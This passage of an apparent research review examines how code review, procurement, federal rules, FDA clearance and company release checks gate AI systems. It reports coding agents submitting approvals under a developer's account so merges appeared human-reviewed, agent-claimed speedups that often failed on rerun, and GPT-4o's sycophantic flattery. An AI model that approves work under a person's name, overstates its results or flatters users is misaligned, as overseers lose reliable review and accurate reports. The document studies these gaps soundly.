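Reviews can be less careful even when a larger share of changes is reviewed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written requests during the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same period, the approval rate for human-written requests in the same projects fell.

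Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have approved more of it and commented less, even if they were just as careful. The decline in approvals of human-written code doesn't settle the question, because it would also be consistent with an improvement in agents alone.

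Reviewers' workload may matter as much as their habits. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, which the company almost exactly reached after ten months. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

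The share of requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review became less common at this company while it was becoming more common in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed. The company may not be typical, since He and colleagues describe it as unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools. The target also counted merges, so nobody got credit for a careful review.

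### Faults after the merge

None of these figures shows whether unreviewed changes cause more problems. The company's records give some reassurance, since AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. That share fell partly because the total grew. The researchers estimate that by the end of the study, reversals per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on code that had become harder to maintain.

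*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined how often merged changes in public projects were later repaired. Of 4,505 agent merges, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a bug fix that edited one of the same files. The researchers then used a language model, which they had compared with human judges, to decide whether each fix corrected the earlier change. Only 4.5% of the merges had such a fix, so counting every fix that shared a file would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

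Over the same period, 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Some of this difference could reflect who looks for faults. The same agent that wrote the original change also opened 70% of the fixes, and agents may be quicker than people to file a small correction as a separate request.

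Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, across all projects, agent merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a project, however, a merge with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably spend more effort on difficult changes, so this doesn't mean that review causes faults. Counting faults after reviewed and unreviewed merges therefore can't reveal the effect of review unless the changes were equally risky to begin with.

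The choice of measure can change which agent looks best. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often projects reversed merged changes within 90 days. They reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. Yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more verified fixes after Codex's merges (5.5%) than after Devin's (3.7%). Codex's changes also got little visible feedback. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 167 of its merged requests and found that 165 had gone in without edits by a reviewer or revisions in response to feedback. Codex's changes may have been good, or simple, or mostly in projects that repair faults rather than reverse the whole change.

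#### What a merge says about a change

Testing what a gate let through is a more direct way to judge it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for changes that agents had proposed to make software faster. In one, the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation in a scheduling program from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the request and merged it after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

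Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes of this kind. Eighteen delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The researchers also managed to run 23 rejected changes, and six of those delivered the claimed gain. The two groups are not comparable, so the difference doesn't show that maintainers chose well. The merged changes all included edits to tests, the rejected ones all came with a reported measurement, and the researchers called their runs of the rejected ones a pilot.

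Acceptance depended heavily on reputation. Projects merged 70% of an agent's speed improvements when it had a good record with them, and 31% to 37% when it had a poor record or none. Including a test made no detectable difference to acceptance. Relying on a track record saves time and may often be sensible, but it can let a weak change through because earlier ones were good.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used a program to scan 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents for likely code problems, and similarly found that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of quality. Rejection is also an unreliable sign of a flaw. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected agent requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33% had no visible reason.

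### Approvals at Bashi AI

All of these studies treat an approval from a person's account as a person's approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company where that assumption failed. Bashi AI is a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, and Manji leads its three-person engineering team. In September 2026, the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a firm protects its customers' data. The audit would require evidence that someone had authorised, tested and approved each change to the product.

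Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code in parallel. The sessions wrote code, reviewed colleagues' requests and merged changes, mostly through Manji's GitHub account. The approval rule required a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October to 16 October, when the study ended, the main branch received 263 merges, not counting routine updates by a bot.

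#### Recomputing the evidence

GitHub was supposed to enforce the rule, but Manji checked every merge again from the stored records. A merge passed this second check if it met two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that went in, and that approval was still valid.
2. The latest run of the required check on that version had started and finished before the merge, and had passed.

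The exact version matters because an author can add code after a colleague approves. All 263 merges met both conditions. The recomputation also found that the company's log listed four merges in the week before 3 October as having passed the check, although three had failed it and the fourth had no run before the merge. It also found that six later merges into intermediate branches, which the rule didn't cover, went ahead before their checks had run. The combined change got a new approval and a passing check before it reached the main branch.

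Manji then searched the saved transcripts of the agents' sessions for the commands that submitted approvals. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the code also carried marks of an agent's work. This meant that an agent had helped produce the change and another session had approved it, although GitHub showed two people.

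| Question about the 71 merges | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which account approved the change? | GitHub's records | Manji's |
| Did the approval apply to the version that went in? | GitHub's records | Yes |
| Who or what submitted the approval? | Session transcripts | An agent |
| Did a person read the code? | None | Unknown |
| Did a person decide to accept it? | None | Unknown |

The last two answers can't be recovered. Manji made some of the decisions and told an agent to pass them on, but left others to agents with instructions to review critically, and kept no record of which were which. Anywhere from 0 to 71 of these merges could therefore have gone through without a person deciding on them. If the rule was meant to have a second person judge each change, some of these merges may have followed it exactly without serving that purpose.

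The other 192 merges had approvals from the two other engineers' accounts, but those may not have been purely human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. In a short survey, one engineer described using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings before deciding. A person still makes the decision, but may miss whatever the agents missed. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. One had found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local computer, although the automated check had passed.

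A recorded approval can also leave out a condition the reviewer set. Just after the study period, the same engineer approved two requests on the condition that the team first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor would treat the changes' approvals as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose how the agents submitted them. No auditor has yet examined the evidence. The case covers two weeks at one small company, and its author directed the agents and manages the two engineers who answered the survey.

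Nobody knows how often agents elsewhere comment on or approve changes through a developer's account. In public projects, these agents would look like human reviewers, so studies of those projects may overstate how much human review takes place. Part of the fall in unreviewed agent changes since 2025 could come from agents reviewing under their users' names, though Agarwal and colleagues' data can't confirm this or rule it out.

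## Procurement and market clearance: interviews, surveys and official records

Even if the software company has reviewed every line of the public-assistance chatbot, the welfare agency still has to decide whether to buy it. A public agency's usual purchase follows these steps:

1. Staff describe a need, such as answering applicants' questions outside office hours.
2. The agency invites suppliers to compete, often through a request for proposals, which sets out what it wants and asks suppliers how they would provide it.
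3. Staff assess the proposals and watch demonstrations by the leading suppliers.
4. The agency and the winner sign a contract that covers price, data, support and liability.
5. The agency puts the system into use and monitors it.

An agency can reject the chatbot or demand corrections at several of these points. But AI also enters agencies through free trials, small card purchases, updates to existing software, and employees' personal accounts, which may bypass some or all of the steps.

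### How seven US cities buy AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few specialised in purchasing. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to build their own.

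In one city's tender, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three suppliers for live demonstrations. Cities had to sign a contract before using a paywalled system, so the employees based their scores on material that the suppliers had prepared. Three of the 19 employees regretted the terms of a contract after problems appeared in use. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

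Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI without a competitive tender. The employees described several other routes.

| Route | What the city may skip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase below a cost threshold | Tender, contract negotiation and sometimes any central record | An employee pays for a subscription with a government card |
| Free tool | The same steps | An employee used a free transcription tool that could expose residents' information |
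| Donation | The same steps | Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software |
| Another government's contract | Tender and often any renegotiation | A city adopts terms that another government agreed |
| New feature in existing software | The decision to buy | Zoom added an AI notetaker, and one city stopped paying for Zoom |

Cost thresholds are meant to focus scrutiny on risky purchases. A procurement director said that they "triage risk" by dollar value. This works as long as expensive purchases tend to be the risky ones, but AI has weakened that relationship. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and a free tool can send confidential records to its supplier as easily as an expensive one.

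The city has no procurement check for subscriptions cheap enough to fall within the limit, so an employee who buys one hasn't bypassed anything. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would therefore make no difference.

Some cities also reviewed AI tools acquired outside the normal purchasing process. One sent every supplier arrangement, including donations, through central review. Three had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools that the purchasing department would never see. The reviewers' authority also mattered. In a city where AI review was mandatory, an IT director refused a purchase because the supplier called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

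Reviewers also need information they can use. A coalition of public agencies has written the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions for AI suppliers, but *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) notes that little is known about how agencies use it. Johnson and colleagues found in interviews that suppliers often refused to answer such questions, citing intellectual property. Those that did answer reported results on their own private datasets, which made products hard to compare. Some employees couldn't tell whether a reported accuracy was good, and one team bought a chatbot without ever discussing hallucination with the supplier. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) adds that even a contractual right to audit a system is often unusable because the system is complex and the supplier restricts access.

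The researchers found the cities through their own contacts and introductions, and large cities are overrepresented. They didn't count purchases, so their conclusion about "most" AI is based on what employees told them. The interviews show how cities end up using unreviewed AI, but the researchers didn't compare the performance of AI that went through a tender with AI that avoided one, so it's unclear whether unreviewed AI is worse.

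### Unapproved use at work

Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

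Other surveys give very different figures. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a Lenovo survey, Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a Cybernews survey, and Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study.

| Survey | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
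|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organisations | Workers using AI outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% |
| 2025 global study | 48,000 people | Use that breaks the employer's policies | 44% |
| Cybernews | More than 1,000 US employees | Use of tools the employer hasn't formally approved | 59% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 31,000 people | AI users who bring their own tools | 78% |
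| MIT | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed | Companies where employees regularly use personal tools | Over 90% |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. The MIT figure is a share of companies, and a company can be counted even if it has few users. If 5% of employees used personal tools, a company with 100 employees would have a 99% chance of at least one user. Bringing your own tool is also not a violation if the employer allows it.

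The 44% figure comes closest to measuring bypass because it counts only employees who broke a rule. It is still inexact, because pasting confidential data into an approved tool breaks a policy without avoiding a purchasing review, and an employee whose company has no policy can't break one. Lenovo and Microsoft also have an interest in the results because they sell products for managed workplace AI.

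A ban can lead employees to hide their use of a helpful tool instead of stopping. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that disallowed generative AI. Some used it secretly, and three participants described running it on a personal laptop. They said giving it up would make them slower than their colleagues. One participant who sometimes supervised others had "turned a blind eye" to such use. These employees got around the rule because they found the tool valuable, not because they expected it to fail a review.

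A tool can be valuable to an employee and still be risky for the employer. Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded secret source code to a public chatbot. In a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security products, one organisation in five reported a data breach due to shadow AI, and organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Companies that can't control shadow AI may have weaker security in general, so unapproved tools may not have caused the whole difference. None of these surveys measured whether employees did better or worse work with unapproved tools than with approved ones.

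### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how US federal agencies are run, sets written rules for the agencies' riskiest AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies extra requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or other significant effects on people's rights or safety, or on certain critical services and assets.

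Before deploying a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and appeals, and collect feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they did all this, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices.

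An agency can lawfully use AI without completing every practice in three situations:

- **Waiver.** Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who may waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must state in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary.
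- **Pilot.** A trial of "limited scale and duration" is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length. People affected should be able to opt out when possible.
- **Not high-impact.** OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including AI that affects people's ability to apply for federal benefits. An agency can decide that a particular system on the list doesn't meet the definition, but it must document the reason.

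A federal version of the public-assistance chatbot would probably be on OMB's list. The agency could still argue that the chatbot only explains the rules and that a human official decides each case, but an applicant who gives up after a wrong answer never reaches that official.

The Chief AI Officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency, so the officer who can waive a safeguard also has a reason to want the system in use. Langevin (2026) reports in *Who Governs Government AI?* that some of these officers are temporary or also hold another post, and that waiver procedures vary between agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, sends waiver requests to a board as well as to the officer. A small criminal justice agency was still writing its procedure. Rules from the Biden administration had also required testing and allowed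 waivers, but the exemption for pilots is new.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Contracts must address the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single supplier. The memorandum encourages agencies to test a system before awarding the contract, using data that resembles real use and that the supplier can't access.

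M-25-21 is less strict on this last point. If an agency can't examine a model directly, it may give its evaluation data to the supplier and collect the results. The supplier could then train on that data, so any later test would need new questions.

OMB added requirements for language models in December 2025. According to the software vendor Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, contracts must require models to follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier doesn't comply. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, but advises agencies to check them before use. Different rules could therefore apply to the same model depending on how an agency acquired it.

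### Compliance with the federal rules

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, and GovExec (2026) attributes 215 of the high-impact uses to the Department of Veterans Affairs. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required risk information. The inventories predate the April 2026 deadline, so these gaps show incomplete reporting but don't prove that agencies failed to test.

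After the AI risk management deadline for federal agencies, FedScoop compared updated inventories and asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reported all required practices | Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Retired a system or moved it back to an earlier stage | Veterans Affairs, four uses |
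| Changed a use to "not high-impact" | Department of Energy, two uses; Environmental Protection Agency, one |
| Left some requirements unfinished | NASA, which had not completed an independent review |
| Gave no reply and published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

Agencies used almost no waivers. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department didn't class as high-impact. The inventories don't show whether agencies complied without needing waivers or found it easier to reclassify a system, which removes all the requirements.

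Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 in the higher-risk category, moved 32 out and moved eight in. For more than half of the 32, the agency reasoned that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 further uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies judged not to be.

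Some of these judgements are easy to defend. The Energy Department reclassified only Microsoft's Copilot products at a national laboratory, where staff may use them for ordinary office work. Others are more doubtful. The 32 included a system that helps FBI field offices prioritise threats. Even if an officer makes every final decision, the ranking can affect which threats the officer examines first.

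Inventories also miss systems that agencies never listed. GAO found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirement dates to 2020. A completed entry records an agency's report that it tested a system, but it doesn't measure whether reviewed systems later make fewer mistakes.

### Clearing medical devices by equivalence

Health care has better data on outcomes, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and keeps records of recalls. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. A company with a new kind of device can instead use the De Novo procedure, which requires independent evidence that the device is safe and effective.

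Clearing a device as equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate, avoids repeating expensive studies for small changes to familiar products. But each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for another, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that gaps in the evidence can pass along this chain. Two programs that detect the same disease in the same kind of scan may also have been trained on data from different patients and make different mistakes.

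The article counts 1,357 AI devices on the market, 78% of them in radiology. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that about half of the devices they examined had a reported clinical performance study when they were authorised. For another quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used past data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

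#### Recalled devices

Two studies have examined whether devices without clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

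Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the recall odds of devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of devices from other companies (2.4 to 14.6).

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Unadjusted recall rates were again lower for devices with a clinical study, but they also differed widely between pure software and products that include hardware.

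| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

After adjustment, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true value lies with 95% probability under the model, is 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower recall rate to a much higher one. Among typical radiology products with hardware and no reported safety problems, the model predicts that 3.7% of those with a clinical study and 4.9% of those without one are recalled within a year.

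Hardware is an obvious confounder, a factor linked to both clinical studies and recalls. A manufacturer can recall a scanner with built-in AI for an electrical fault that no software test would find. Suppose that clinical studies have no effect, and that manufacturers recall 2% of software-only devices and 12% of those with hardware. If 10% of the devices with a study include hardware and 50% of the others do, the recall rates will be 3% and 7%. That gap is close to the one in the table. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

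Ren and colleagues may also adjust for too much. Their model adjusts for problems reported after release, such as incorrect use and unexpected outputs. If a lack of testing causes these problems and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them understates the harm. The model is also designed to pull uncertain estimates towards no effect, because it has more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices. The true association could therefore be stronger than 1.39.

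The studies don't independently confirm each other, since both use the FDA's list and many of the same devices. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of harm. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest investors may press these companies to launch too early. Products that sell more units also give users more chances to notice a fault. In Ren and colleagues' data, 92% of the devices without a clinical study had no recalls, either because they worked or because nobody had detected their failures.

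#### Testing in hospitals

A device that worked in its manufacturer's study may work less well on a particular hospital's patients. Windecker and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the clinical studies reported results by sex, and only a quarter covered age groups. To learn how a model performs on its own patients, a hospital would often have to test it on its own records.

Such a test needs many cases. Suppose a model found 90% of cancers in the manufacturer's study but finds only 80% at the hospital. With 50 confirmed cancers, the hospital's estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, too wide to detect the difference reliably. With 200 cancers, the margin would be about 5.5 points. If one scan in 20 shows cancer, the hospital would need 4,000 scans to reach 200.

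Testing for bias takes even more scans, because the hospital would need about 40,000 to measure accuracy equally well in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. A small hospital might therefore be able to check a model's overall accuracy but not whether the model fails one group of patients more often. The two recall studies didn't record whether hospitals had tested the devices themselves, so they can't show how many faults local testing catches.

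### What buyers' terms select for

A buyer's contract terms also affect which systems it ends up with. The US Army rejected a proposal for an AI targeting system because the licences would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Other terms filter suppliers by what they are willing to disclose or allow, which may have little to do with how well their products work.

In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave four leading AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to GAO. One went to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.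 When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

The department relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled against one, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed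 and was considering whether to seek further review.

A requirement to allow all lawful uses selects for suppliers that will give up their own restrictions. One argument for it is that elected governments and courts, rather than companies, normally decide what an army may do. Another is that a commander may not want to depend on a tool whose supplier can object to a mission. But a supplier's restriction can also be a safeguard, for example if the company knows that its model is unreliable for a certain use. A buyer that excludes every supplier with such restrictions loses that safeguard and must find out about the weakness in some other way.

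The term may also influence companies that never enter a dispute. A developer that hopes for military contracts has a reason to drop its restrictions before negotiations begin, and outsiders would see only that it had no restrictions. The dispute was about permitted uses, so its outcome is not evidence that Claude was better or worse than the models that might replace it. No public data compare how those models perform in the military work at issue.

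### The case for lighter procurement

Heavy purchasing rules burden small suppliers most. If answering a tender and documenting a system costs $200,000, that is 2% of a $10 million contract but 40% of a $500,000 one. A large company can also reuse the paperwork and legal team for its next bid. A small supplier may therefore decide not to compete, even if its product is better.

Delay matters more for AI than for most purchases because the products change quickly. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, and that agencies buying at this pace are no longer buying innovation. A GSA official compared today's market to the early search engines and warned against committing to a product that competitors will soon overtake, as happened to AltaVista. Brookings notes that a pilot may be obsolete before the agency can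 expand it.

These accounts show how rules cause delay, but not how much good the rules prevent. GAO chose the 13 purchases it examined for variety, so they don't represent federal buying as a whole. It did not compare the suppliers or systems that succeed under heavy rules with those that succeed under light ones. There is still no measure of how often heavy rules exclude a useful product or stop a flawed one.

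Lighter routes can favour established companies too. Some are open only to suppliers that already have a contract with an agency or whose software it already uses. GSA acquired one chatbot it had not asked for because the supplier of its maintenance software offered it as an extra. The Defense Department can also use special agreements that avoid many standard rules, partly to attract companies that don't usually sell to the government. GAO warns that these agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

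Buying AI faster can mean losing the ability to require testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. Because a new contract would have taken too long, the agency used an existing one, whose terms did not let it require the supplier to test the system after the award. The agency has since retired the system, though the Government Accountability Office doesn't report why.

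Agencies can sometimes buy quickly and still test. The team behind Maven, a military program that analyses images to find potential targets, gave small contracts to several suppliers and tried their products before making larger purchases. Veterans Affairs tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It retired the system in January 2023, before it entered production, because officials concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. They kept no record of what they learned, although the department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.

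## Case reports of release decisions in AI companies

Veterans Affairs kept no record of what it learned from the system it rejected, and AI companies rarely explain publicly why they released one model and held back another. Outsiders mostly learn about these decisions when a company publishes an account of a mistake, a journalist obtains documents or a witness testifies in court. Most of the known cases concern OpenAI. In one case, a model passed its tests and then misbehaved. Two others involve alleged bypasses of review, and in several more, reviewers delayed or stopped a model.

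### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

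The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review, including an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it examined | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
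| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No reported reason to block the release |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh good test results against a vague objection from some of its staff. It released the update and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

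#### Why the test results outweighed the testers' doubts

OpenAI's launch procedure favoured measured results over testers' impressions. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. There was no pass mark for a tester's unease, so nobody could say that the update had failed. Anyone who wanted to stop the launch would have had to argue against favourable numbers without being able to name the fault.

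The user ratings were also a poor guide to sycophancy, because people often like answers that agree with them and can rate a model highly for that reason. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without exposing the problem.

Training probably made the ratings even less informative. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI then evaluated the combined model in an A/B test that relied partly on the same kind of rating used to train it. This had the same effect as evaluation gaming, though nobody intended it.

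An invented example shows how much weight the testers' doubts might deserve. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and users like 90% of both faulty and sound updates. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If the two signals are otherwise unrelated, the odds that an update is faulty when users like it and testers doubt it are 1/9 × 1 × 3 = 1/3, a 25% chance. The A/B test doesn't affect this figure because faulty and sound updates do equally well on it.

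Such an update is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so rejecting it outright could be a mistake. But a 25% chance of a fault would justify spending a few days looking for it before releasing the update to everyone. The real percentages are unknown. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account omits how often testers had doubts about the ones that turned out well. If they nearly always had doubts, their doubts in April were weak evidence of a fault.

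OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had an earlier version it considered acceptable.

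### The Deployment Safety Board

The GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's existing checks. Witnesses in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in California in 2026, described one model that had allegedly avoided a check and another that had nearly done so. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its rival xAI, accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. OpenAI argued that the suit was primarily an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

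In both cases, release required approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through this review.

#### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

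Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to establish reliable safety procedures before its models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

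The New Yorker had published a similar account in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises it. According to the magazine, the test took place in 2022, OpenAI had advised against it, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

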